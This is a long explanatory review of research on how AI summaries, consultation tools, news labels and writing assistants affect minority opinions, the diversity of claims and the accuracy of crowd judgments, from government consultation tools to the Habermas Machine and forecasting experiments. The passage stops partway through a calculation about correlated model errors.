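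2. Extraction. LLMs read the responses in batches and list the themes in each. If ten of 1,000 people mention a cracked bearing and a batch holds 50 responses, there is only about a 9% chance that the batch mentions the crack more than once. An LLM looking for recurring themes may ignore a single mention. The tool repeats this step several times and reshuffles the responses, which gives a rare view more than one chance.
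3. Merging. An LLM combines similar themes. "The north bearing is cracked" may disappear into "concerns about safety", which gives an engineer nothing specific to check.
4. Mapping. After officials have edited the list of themes, several LLMs decide which themes each response mentions, and a theme counts only if most of them agree. If three models independently recognise a common theme 90% of the time, their majority recognises it 97% of the time. If each recognises an unusual theme only 40% of the time, their majority does so 35% of the time.
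5. Drafting. Officials write the final report. The department encourages them to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving exact percentages, because people who answer consultations are not a representative sample of the public. This avoids false precision, but it also hides the size of the minority.

### Summaries of a thousand opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how well summaries by 18 LLMs covered minority opinions. It collected 1,000 written opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. The LLMs then summarised each set. A smaller model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary captured each person's opinion.

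All 18 LLMs captured self-described minority opinions less well than other opinions, with a gap of up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. A second test used software to find the 10% of opinions that least resembled others on the same side or topic, and the average gap for these was 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. For randomly chosen opinions, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002, so the effect is real but small. For comparison, the best and worst LLMs' overall scores for summary quality differed by about 0.07.

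The two tests identified almost entirely different people. Those who felt they were in the minority often wrote something quite common, such as that they were unsure and needed more data. People with unusual arguments often didn't realise their arguments were unusual. One wrote that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. The second group probably matters more for collective accuracy, because an unusual argument may contain information that nobody else has, although it may also be wrong or irrelevant.

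Some gap is unavoidable because no short summary can describe 1,000 opinions equally well. Even a summary that gave each view space in proportion to its support would capture common opinions better than rare ones. The study did not include summaries written by people, so it doesn't show whether people would do better. The scoring model is also imperfect, with a correlation with human ratings of about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose LLM judge.

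Summary quality stopped improving once the LLMs had about 100 opinions to summarize. A consultation with 1,000 responses may therefore get no better a summary than one with 100.

### Government consultation tools

The Department for Transport compared its tool's themes with lists that people had compiled separately from the same responses. Across 11 questions, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes on those lists (75%), ranging from 57% to 85% by question. Only half of the tool's themes matched one on the lists. The rest could be inventions, minor points or real themes that people had missed, and the evaluation didn't distinguish between these.

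The tool also looks for what the department calls "golden insights", points that only a few respondents make but that matter for policy. In live consultations, it found 90% of the 749 rare themes on the officials' final lists. However, the officials started from the tool's own list and checked it against a random sample of responses, so they were unlikely to notice a rare view that the tool had missed. An official would need to read 299 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a view held by 1% of respondents, and almost 3,000 for a view held by 0.1%. Officials took between one and five hours to review 100 responses, so reviewing 3,000 would take 30 to 150 hours. The department did not test rare themes against lists compiled independently by people.

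Another British tool, Consult, has a similar design. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), 125 reviewers checked how the tool had sorted responses to a consultation on disability benefits. They left its choices unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers who checked the same response gave identical answers 65% of the time. *Consult Evaluation* also describes an earlier test on Scottish responses about cosmetic procedures, in which reviewers left 60% unchanged. In the benefits test, reviewers saw the tool's answer first and took a median of 19 seconds, so some may have accepted it too readily.

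When the benefits reviewers made changes, they added themes almost three times as often as they removed them. They also marked 4.5% of responses as making a point that no theme on the list covered. The Incubator for AI took this as reassurance that the list had no major gaps, which is reasonable if the aim is to find the most common themes. But 4.5% is about 3,200 of the roughly 70,700 responses in the main phase of the test, and a policymaker who reads only the counts will not learn what those people wrote. The evaluation also excluded themes found in fewer than 5% of responses from its check of whether the tool ranked themes correctly.

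Consult did equally well for people with and without disabilities. Reviewers marked 4.41% of responses from people with disabilities as not fitting any theme, compared with 4.39% of responses from people without them. This is good evidence that Consult is fair to people with disabilities as a group, but it doesn't show how well Consult represents rare views, since people in either group can hold common or rare views.

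Both tools can help minority views even if they are imperfect, because they look for themes in every available response, while officials sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses to a large consultation.

### Agents that argue for people

A forum could avoid a single summary by giving each person an AI agent that interviews them and then argues on their behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, first with simulated people. The agents had to agree on a written policy in each of 1,000 discussions, and they always did so at the earliest possible point. This doesn't show that the people they represented would have agreed, because a vague text can satisfy almost anyone.

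The researchers therefore had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for the others. They measured a person's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one that person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the percentage the person wanted for each priority and gᵢ is the percentage the group gave it. If someone wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

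Anthis and colleagues simulated 5,947 discussions and found that people had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or were based on Claude Opus 5. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference. The researchers didn't compare minority with majority preferences, but their results suggest that a minority view could gain or lose influence for reasons unrelated to the evidence for it.

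In a second experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of contributing. On average, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they personally joined a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and then wrote the policy. Most felt that their agent had represented them accurately, though one complained that their agent was "steamrolled".

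### The Habermas Machine

The best-known favourable result comes from an earlier system, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. Participants wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One LLM drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose a winning statement. Participants then criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to write a new statement.

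In 75 groups, a randomly chosen member was also trained to act as a mediator and promised a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view.

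The later paper *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the statements revised after the criticism round gave minorities more than their share. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time, so including dissent did not make the statements less popular.

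How much a dissenter's view counts depends partly on the voting rule. Suppose a system predicts that five people will rate one statement 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1 out of 7, and another 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. The first wins if the ratings are added up, and also in a ranked election, because four of the five people prefer it. The second wins if the rule is to choose the statement whose lowest rating is highest. Researchers tested both kinds of rule in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. Designers can therefore choose openly how much to protect a minority, which they can't easily do when an LLM is just given the comments and asked for a summary.

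These results may not carry over to large consultations. A lone dissenter makes up 20% of a group of five and can object to the draft in person, but makes up 0.1% of a consultation of 1,000 and usually doesn't see the draft. The same team replicated its main findings with a representative sample of the UK population, but again in small groups.

The questions also had no right answers, so the experiments measured approval and agreement instead of accuracy. Groups were less divided after using the machine, and support for the majority position grew. On a factual question, this would be an improvement only if the majority was right. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more basic objection by Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. On this reading, Habermas never argued that discussion should aim at consensus.

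### The variety of claims in chatbot answers

People can also get a summary by asking a chatbot, without anyone organising a consultation. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many different claims such answers contain. They put 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics to 27 LLMs released between late 2022 and 2025. They then split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million individual claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

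They then calculated the effective number of claims, which is the exponential of the entropy used to measure podcast listeners' range:

effective number = exp(−Σ p × ln(p))

Here p is the share of all claims that belong to one group. If a chatbot makes four claims equally often, the effective number is 4. If it makes one claim 70% of the time and the other three 10% of the time each, the effective number is about 2.6. A claim therefore adds little to the effective number if the chatbot rarely makes it.

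No LLM matched the top 40 Google results for each topic. The search results had an effective number of 3,110 claims, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied LLM. Search was thus at least 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 16% less varied than search. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison and puts GPT-5 at 18.7% less.)

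Retrieval, in which the LLM reads web pages before it answers, narrowed the gap considerably, raising the effective number of claims by about 70% on average, from roughly 940 to 1,600. It helped more on topics where the search results were varied, such as topics about the United States. Newer generations of models also gave more varied answers than older ones in every family except Qwen, contrary to what many people expected. Within a generation, larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

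Wright and colleagues compared everything in 40 web pages with everything produced by 200 chatbot requests. Someone who opens only the first two search results may therefore see fewer claims than someone who reads one long chatbot answer. The difference in variety matters more for a crowd than for one reader, because people who open different pages bring different information to a vote or an average. But the measure counts false claims as well as true ones, and Wright and colleagues did not check which were true, so removing errors from a source could make it less varied.

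### The same style or the same claims

Many people also use LLMs to write or improve their comments before a curator sees them. If a hundred people keep their own estimates of the repair time but express them in the same smooth prose, the average estimate doesn't change, but it does if they also adopt the LLM's estimate or its reasons.

Suppose that the hundred people's estimates have independent errors with a variance of 1, and that each person moves 30% of the way towards an LLM's estimate. If the LLM's error is independent of theirs and also has a variance of 1, each person's error variance falls to 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. But the error variance of their average rises from 0.01 to about 0.095, because they now share part of the LLM's error. Their average would improve only if the LLM were at least as accurate as the average of about 18 of these people.

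Similarly, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported in 2024 that, in an early experiment on short stories, generative AI made individual writers' work more creative but made their stories less diverse as a group. Stories have no right answer, however, so greater similarity doesn't make them less accurate.

Essays by LLMs can be alike in what they argue as well as in style. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 human essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five LLMs on the same questions. It counted a main argument as unique if no other essay in the comparison made substantially the same one. By this measure, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the LLMs'. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five LLMs recommended keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing sterility. Two of the nine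 human writers made that argument, while others wrote about religious ritual, advertising or cultural differences.

Asking the LLMs for varied essays helped them cover more of the human arguments, but mainly the common ones. The five models' essays together included 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. A single model's essays typically included about half of all the human arguments. Many of the model's additional ideas matched no human writer's argument, so variety alone isn't evidence that an LLM has recovered the views it left out.

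The *Times* invited these writers, probably in part because they would disagree, so ordinary commenters may be more alike. The LLMs also wrote whole essays, which is more than most people ask of a writing assistant. One test came closer to assisted writing by giving the LLM a real writer's main argument, tone and background. When the same LLM wrote for different people who shared a main argument, 18.4% of its supporting points were unique, compared with 41.0% when people wrote for themselves. People's points were usually more concrete, citing a particular flood or a type of bicycle lane, for example, while the LLMs tended to give general principles. General points are harder for readers to check and less likely to contain local knowledge.

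Maurice Jakesch and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who wrote with an opinionated language model changed their own views as well as their text. If many people use the same model, their votes could become correlated even if nobody reads anyone else's comments.

Kim, Chang and colleagues also tested whether automatic evaluators favour common arguments. When people had written the essays, all six evaluators preferred an argument that several essays shared to a unique one in 59% to 75% of debates, although one of these results could be due to chance. This is more direct evidence of a preference for agreement than the tests of polished prose provide. But common arguments may also be better on average, and the study did not measure whether any were true.

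### Help for people who write poorly

AI help can also bring in views that would otherwise be missed. Someone who knows about bridge bearings but writes poor English may not comment at all, or may write something that readers and AI rankers overlook. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, ChatGPT made experts from non-English-speaking countries easier to recognise. If an LLM corrects Ben's spelling and keeps his estimates of ten weeks for the deck and sixteen for the bearings, the crowd gets the same information in a more readable comment. If it rewrites his comment as a general paragraph about how infrastructure projects often face delays, the comment may rank higher but no longer contains his estimates.

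An LLM can also protect people who are afraid to disagree. *Who Does What?* describes a system in which a group member privately tells an AI about a minority opinion, and the AI presents it to the others as its own. The dissenter avoids the social consequences of speaking up, but the others can't ask who holds the view or why. An LLM that argues against the majority without representing a real dissenter may be less useful. In another experiment the paper covers, an LLM playing devil's advocate had little effect on how well groups used advice from an AI.

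## Crowds that see the curator's verdict

Some residents change their estimates after reading an AI summary of the comments about the bridge repair, and the next summary draws on the changed estimates. The AI may then count the effect of its own output as public opinion. Most experiments on such loops showed people other people's guesses rather than an AI's. Research on AI curators has relied mainly on mathematical models and simulations.

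### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw their group's average on two of the questions, every member's estimates on another two, and nothing on the other two.

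When students saw each other's estimates, their answers became much more alike and they became more confident, but the group's combined answer hardly improved. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. If six estimates are too low and six are too high, someone looking at the whole range gets a good idea of where the truth lies. Seeing other people's estimates reduced the number on the side with fewer estimates by about one.

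Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) got a more encouraging result in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They asked groups of 40 people to estimate things like the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Each person guessed alone, then could revise the guess twice. In 13 groups, each person saw the average guess of four others, so nobody had more influence than anyone else. Another 13 groups formed a star, in which 39 people saw only the guess of one central person, who saw the average of theirs. Eight control groups revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's.

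The table measures errors in standard deviations of people's first guesses.

| | First guess | Third guess |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised groups: error of the group's mean | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Decentralised groups: average individual error | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Decentralised groups: spread of the guesses | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Control groups: error of the group's mean | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Stars where the central person's guess pulled towards the truth: error of the group's mean | 0.56 | 0.32 |
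| Stars where it pulled away from the truth: error of the group's mean | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The decentralised groups became more accurate even though their guesses became much more alike. Individuals improved more than the group did, because the group's average already included much of what each person learned from the others.

The accuracy of the star networks depended on the central person's guess, which pulled the group in the wrong direction on 27 of 57 tasks. Choosing that person by past accuracy would not have helped much, because people's accuracy on one kind of task was almost unrelated to their accuracy on another, with average correlations of 0.03 to 0.04.

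### Why the two experiments differ

Suppose the bridge repair will take 20 weeks, and five people guess 8, 10, 12, 16 and 24 weeks. They then see some of the guesses and, except where noted in the table, move halfway towards what they see. In the last two rows, the central person sees the average of the other four.

| What they see | Revised guesses | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8, 10, 12, 16, 24 | 14 | 12 |
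| The average of all five | 11, 12, 13, 15, 19 | 14 | 13 |
| The same, but the two most accurate people move only a quarter of the way | 11, 12, 13, 15.5, 21.5 | 14.6 | 13 |
| Only the guess of 24 | 16, 17, 18, 20, 17.75 | 17.75 | 17.75 |
| Only the guess of 8 | 11.75, 9, 10, 12, 16 | 11.75 | 11.75 |

If everyone moves the same proportion of the way towards the overall average, the mean stays where it was. It improves only if more accurate people move less. Becker and colleagues found that people with better first guesses tended to revise them less, even compared with people whose guesses were equally far from what they saw. They may have known that they were right, or they may have concentrated on the task and paid less attention to the others.

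The median can improve even without this tendency. A few high guesses pull the average above most people's guesses, so when people move towards it, the median rises. This helps if the truth is higher still, as it is here. If the repair took only 11 weeks, the same movement would make the median less accurate.

Lorenz and colleagues judged their groups by the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very large numbers, because a few enormous guesses made the ordinary mean useless. On the question about murders, the students' first guesses had an ordinary mean of 838 and a geometric mean of 174, while the true number was 198. The groups that saw the average became slightly more accurate, which Lorenz and colleagues attribute to the high average pulling guesses upward. On questions that people tend to overestimate, the same pull could have made the groups less accurate.

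The two experiments therefore conflict less than they seem. Both found a large loss of diversity and a small change in the group's error, which was clearer in the larger groups. Centralisation, which Centola (2022) calls the key network property for the wisdom of crowds in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, can't explain the difference between these experiments, since nobody in Lorenz and colleagues' groups was at the centre. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on the combination of centralisation and the distribution of first estimates.

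A curator that shows everyone the plain average of all comments resembles the decentralised case, while one that shows everyone its own verdict is more like the central person in a star network or the opinion leader in the voting model.

### One AI label on a news story

Some platforms use AI labels to warn users that a news story may be false. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models users who judge such a story one after another. The story is equally likely to be true or false. Each user has a private impression that is right with probability q, and they all see the same label, which is right with probability α. Users also see earlier users' judgments, but not the impressions behind them.

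The evidence from a source that is right with probability x has the weight

L(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

A rational user adds up the evidence:

log-odds that the story is true = ±L(α) + evidence from earlier judgments ± L(q)

The sign is plus if the label or impression points to "true" and minus if it points to "false". The user judges the story true if the total is above zero.

The first user has no earlier judgments to consider. If α is greater than q, L(α) is greater than L(q), so the first user repeats the label even when their impression contradicts it. The second user can work out that the first would have repeated the label whatever they thought of the story, so the first judgment adds no evidence and the second user faces the same choice. The same is true for everyone after them, so they all repeat the label and nobody's private impression becomes visible. If α equals q, the label and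 a contrary impression cancel out, and users are assumed to follow the label.

For example, suppose impressions are right 70% of the time, and a label that is right 85% of the time marks the story as true. The label makes the odds 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1, in favour of "true". A contrary impression divides them by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, leaving odds of about 2.4 to 1. That is a probability of 71%, so the user still judges the story true.

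If the label is right only 60% of the time, the odds that it is right start at 1.5 to 1, and a contrary impression lowers that probability to 39%. The first user therefore follows their own impression, and the second user can infer what it was. If the first user agrees with the label, the label and that user's impression together outweigh any one person's impression, so everyone else follows the label. Overturning the label takes two users in a row who disagree with it. If the first user disagrees but the second sides with the label, their judgments cancel out and the third user is in the same position as the first.

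The crowd therefore settles on the truth with probability q/(1 − q + q²) if the label is right and q²/(1 − q + q²) if it is wrong.

| | Label right 85% of the time | Label right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of users who reveal their impression | 0 | about 1.8 |
| Crowd right when the label is right | 100% | 89% |
| Crowd right when the label is wrong | 0% | 62% |
| Crowd right overall | 85% | 78% |

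The better label makes the crowd more accurate overall but leaves it unable to correct the label's mistakes. Either way, a thousand users reveal no more than the first few do. If 61 users voted without seeing the label or each other's judgments, their vote would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

Users who repeat the label add no evidence. If the label is right 85% of the time and ten users repeat it, the chance that they are right is still 85%. A reader who took them for ten independent judges, each right 85% of the time, would put the chance above 99.9%.

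Users can also trust a label too much. If a label is right 55% of the time but users believe it is right more than 70% of the time, they all follow it and are right 55% of the time. If they treated it as weak evidence, the crowd would be right about 77% of the time. By the same calculation, following the label is better than treating it as weak evidence only if the label is right more than about 84.5% of the time. The threshold is higher if spreading a false story does more harm than rejecting a true one.

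### What people did with the label

Lu and colleagues fitted their model to data from an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of judgments. In each sequence, 11 people took turns judging whether a news story was real. The AI label was right 75% of the time, while people's own impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time. Fully rational participants who knew both figures would have given the label as much weight as about 18 impressions and always followed it.

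Most people gave the label much less weight. When they saw it after forming an impression, it counted about half as much as that impression and the same as 3.5 earlier users' judgments. When they saw it first, it counted the same as 6.1 earlier users' judgments. About 20% of people gave the label at least as much weight as their own impression, so they tended to follow it. About 46% relied much more on their own impression, and the rest did not clearly fit either group.

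Even so, a wrong label could mislead groups. Those that saw one reached the right answer well under half the time, compared with about 54% for groups without a label.

Always following the label would still have been better overall, because it would have made every group right 75% of the time. A majority of 11 independent people who are each right 51.5% of the time is right only about 54% of the time, so these people had little private knowledge for the label to suppress. A label would do more harm where users have information that the AI lacks, for example when residents can see whether anyone is working on the bridge.

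### Giving users different labels

If users saw different AI labels, a mistake in one label would not affect every user. Lu and colleagues simulated this with 60 users whose impressions were right 70% of the time. Some users gave the labels too little weight and others too much. With labels that were right 85% of the time, replacing one shared label with a separate label for each user raised the crowd's accuracy from 85% to 99%. With labels that were right 60% of the time, accuracy rose from 77% to 88%.

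But much of this gain comes from having 60 independent AI judgments instead of one. A platform with 60 such judgments could combine them directly. If each label is right 60% of the time, the majority of 60 labels is right about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for the simulated crowd. Since real AI systems share many of their mistakes, the gain would probably be much smaller in practice.

Lu and colleagues also simulated calling in an expert when users take unusually long to agree, because slow agreement is more common when the label is wrong. This worked poorly when many users followed the label immediately. In the mixed crowd with the better label, only 13% of cases triggered an expert review, and the crowd's accuracy on stories with a wrong label rose only from 19% to 31%.

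### An AI that learns from the people it informs

The label in this model never changes, but many AI systems learn from what people write, including what people have picked up from AI. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study this loop with a standard model in which people repeatedly average their own beliefs with those of the people they listen to. Everyone starts with an independent estimate of some quantity, and all the estimates are equally good. An AI then combines people's beliefs into a synthesis, which people in turn take into account:

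next synthesis = m × current synthesis + (1 − m) × weighted average of people's beliefs

next belief = (1 − b) × average belief of the people one listens to + b × current synthesis

Here b is how much a person relies on the AI, and m is the share of the old synthesis that the AI keeps, so an AI with a low m updates quickly. The weights in the average reflect how much each group contributes to the AI's training data.

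Over time, everyone comes to hold the same belief. The best that belief could be is the plain average of all the first estimates. The distance between the two is the learning gap:

learning gap = |final shared belief − average of the first estimates|

A gap can exist even without AI. Suppose two thirds of a town live north of the river and one third south, and people are five times as likely to listen to someone from their own side. Northerners should have 67% of the influence on the final belief, but they have 76% because they reinforce each other's views.

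According to Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, an AI that gives each side its fair weight may or may not reduce this gap, depending on how fast it updates and who relies on it.

| Reliance on the AI | Northerners' influence without AI | With a fast AI (m = 0.1) | With a slow AI (m = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on both sides | 76% | 71% | 68% |
| 5% in the north, 90% in the south | 76% | 80% | 72% |

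If both sides rely on the AI equally, it brings northerners' influence closer to 67% at either speed. If southerners rely on it heavily and northerners hardly do, the fast AI widens the gap. Southerners soon repeat the AI's synthesis instead of their own estimates, so the AI gets little new information from them, while northerners keep supplying their own views. The slow AI does better because its synthesis draws mainly on what people believed before they heard from it.

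Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for sufficiently segregated populations. If the AI updates faster than a threshold, essentially no choice of training weights reduces the gap for every combination of reliance and every level of segregation in the range they consider. If it updates more slowly, such weights exist. An AI that fails to reduce the gap in some towns may still reduce it in a town whose habits its designers know.

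In this model, slow updating does no harm because no new evidence arrives after the start. On a real forum, an AI that kept 90% of its old synthesis would be slow to report that engineers had found a second cracked bearing.

Training data that over-represent the majority make the problem worse. In the same town, if both sides rely on the AI equally and northerners have more than 80% of the weight, the gap is always larger than without AI, and it grows as the two sides become more segregated. When people rely on the AI only a little, giving southerners extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation but can overcorrect when segregation is low or very high.

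### Several local AIs or one global AI

Acemoglu and colleagues then consider two topics, each known to only one group. For example, engineers might know about the bridge and nurses about the local hospital. Each topic has a local AI that learns only from the group that knows the topic, and that group relies on the AI more than the other group does. These local AIs reduce the learning gap on both topics compared with having no AI.

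Replacing them with a single global AI makes the gap larger on at least one topic, because the global AI must use the same weights for both topics. If it gives engineers most of the weight, it does well on the bridge and badly on the hospital. Equal weights are a poor compromise for both.

This result depends on restricting the global AI to one set of weights. A global AI that could recognise engineers' comments about bridges and nurses' comments about hospitals would not face the same trade-off. The model also assumes that the local AIs learn from the right people. Finally, it assumes that people who know nothing about a topic start with an estimate of zero rather than no opinion, so giving them any weight pulls the shared belief away from the truth. The argument is strongest for a curator that applies the same measure of quality to every subject, such as one that favours commenters who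 write the most or the best.

### When cheap answers leave out rare ones

An AI can also affect what people know by making common information much easier to get than rare information. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulates 25 people who repeatedly choose whether to learn something from the full range of knowledge, get an answer more easily from an AI, or do nothing. The full range follows a bell-shaped curve, and the AI supplies only answers within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle. Public knowledge consists of the 100 things people learned most recently.

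People gain more when what they learn brings public knowledge closer to the full range of what there is to know, so rare information becomes more valuable once others have neglected it. But they can judge its value only from earlier rounds, and every ten rounds a new generation assumes that public knowledge is all there is to know.

Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the full range on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI answers cost as much as others, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. The effect was small when the AI left out only very rare answers, those beyond two standard deviations. Without new generations, public knowledge lost some of its range but did not keep narrowing.

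Peterson's default AI leaves out more than two fifths of the full range, which is a severe restriction. Real systems may be less narrow, since Wright and colleagues found GPT-5's answers only somewhat less varied than search results.

A narrower range doesn't necessarily make a crowd's average less accurate, either. Peterson's AI cuts off both ends of a symmetrical curve equally, so the average doesn't change. If a town's estimates for the bridge repair ran from 4 to 20 weeks and averaged 12, a curator that showed only those between 9 and 15 could leave the average unchanged. But people would no longer know that 20 weeks was possible, which matters if the council has to decide how long to hire a ferry.

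### AI systems trained on each other's output

AI systems can also lose rare information without any people involved, which researchers call model collapse. Rare words and facts drop out of the text that a language model produces, so a model trained on that text is even less likely to produce them. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having several different models slows this. They trained 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models on a fixed collection of Wikipedia text, divided among the models. The models then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the models for the next round of training.

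They measured how well the models could predict human-written text. A single model trained on all the text did best at first but deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, a group of four did best on average. The group of 16 started worst, because each model had so little text to learn from, but improved over time. When the models were almost three times as large, a group of 16 did best over ten rounds.

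Different models lose different things, so one model's text can restore what another has lost. But each model in a larger group also trained on less text per round, which Hodel and West argue helps too once the text has become poor. They report further tests in which the amount of text could not fully explain the result.

The main models had about 125 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which makes them far smaller than current systems. Predicting human text well is also different from making true statements. The experiment supports keeping several AI systems with different training data if they will learn from each other's output for a long time, but it doesn't show how much false information this would prevent.

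### Whether people look for what is missing

Peterson's result depends on people failing to seek out rare information. When the simulated people learned faster which kinds of information had been valuable, they bought more of the rare kind, which could offset a larger discount on AI answers. When they learned slowly, public knowledge collapsed further.

The failures in Acemoglu and colleagues' model depend on a similar assumption that, after their first estimates, people learn only from each other and the AI, and never reconsider how much to rely on the AI. A resident who checked the bridge every month would add evidence that no synthesis contained, and might stop trusting an AI that was repeatedly wrong.

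In Lu and colleagues' model, every user has an equally good impression and none of them investigates further. Someone who inspected the bearings and judged their condition correctly 95% of the time would have odds of 19 to 1 of being right, enough to justify contradicting a label with odds of 5.7 to 1. It would be difficult to get later users to recognise that this judgment was better informed than the others. The warning about false agreement holds even if a few people investigate, because the judgments of everyone who merely repeated the label still add no evidence.

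Hodel and West's experiment included no people who could search for anything. When they replaced 10% of the machine-written text with original human text in each round, performance improved, most of all for the single model. The best number of models changed little. Fresh human contributions may therefore reduce the damage without removing the advantage of having different AI systems.

Searching for rare information also has to be worth the effort. In Peterson's model, people are rewarded in proportion to how much they improve public knowledge, as if each discovery came with a patent. Someone who spends a day reading the contractor's reports and posts the results on a forum usually gets no such reward, and even less if the curator ranks the comment too low for anyone to see.

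## Measured effects of AI on the accuracy of crowds

Researchers can use models to show how AI might make a crowd less accurate, but to find out whether it does, they have to compare the crowd's combined answer with the truth, both with and without AI. A few have done so, mostly for forecasts and medical diagnoses.

### Forecasting with an LLM assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) expected an LLM assistant to make individual forecasters more accurate but the crowd less accurate. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online forecast six numbers for December, such as the closing value of a US stock index and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea. Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo. One group's version had instructions to follow the methods of unusually accurate forecasters, and the other's to be overconfident and neglect how often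 similar events had happened before.

The control group used DaVinci-003, a weaker LLM instructed not to give forecasts. No group worked without AI, so the experiment only compares different AI assistants. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment also doesn't isolate what caused the improvement.

Schoenegger and colleagues measured crowd accuracy by taking each group's median on each question and averaging the results. The table gives errors in standard deviations of the control group's errors, so lower is better.

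| | Control | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions: average person | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| All six questions: crowd | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Without the Bitcoin question: average person | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Without the Bitcoin question: crowd | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the two assistants reduced individual errors by 24% and 28%, and neither made the crowd less accurate. But one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected the results. Many people answered far too low, perhaps because they confused the network's computing power with Bitcoin's price. The overconfident assistant's users gave much higher answers, which were closer to the truth.

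Without the Bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant still made individuals more accurate, but it almost doubled the crowd's error. When asked directly, this assistant gave forecasts that were too high on all six questions, so it may have corrected wild guesses while pushing more typical ones upwards. The careful assistant improved both individual and crowd accuracy. Schoenegger and colleagues dropped the Bitcoin question only after seeing the data, and concluded that their results did not consistently support the prediction that the crowd would become less accurate. Their description does not make clear whether they scored the median forecast or took the median of people's errors, which would measure a typical person's accuracy instead of the crowd's.

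They had planned the sample size to detect a small difference between individuals, 0.2 standard deviations, 80% of the time. That doesn't give the crowd comparison the same power, because each group supplied only one crowd, which answered six questions. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two crowds, a common approximation is

questions needed ≈ (2.8/d)²

Here d is the average difference between the crowds' errors, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across questions. With six questions, d would have to be at least 1.1, a very large effect. The experiment could easily have missed moderate harm or benefit, and recruiting more people would not have solved this.

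### Three LLMs and the forecasters on Metaculus

Outside experiments, forecasters choose whether to consult an LLM. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro examined whether LLMs share biases and whether forecasters have picked them up. Spiro used data from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probabilities of future events.

The first study gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the three models are equivalent to

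3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.18

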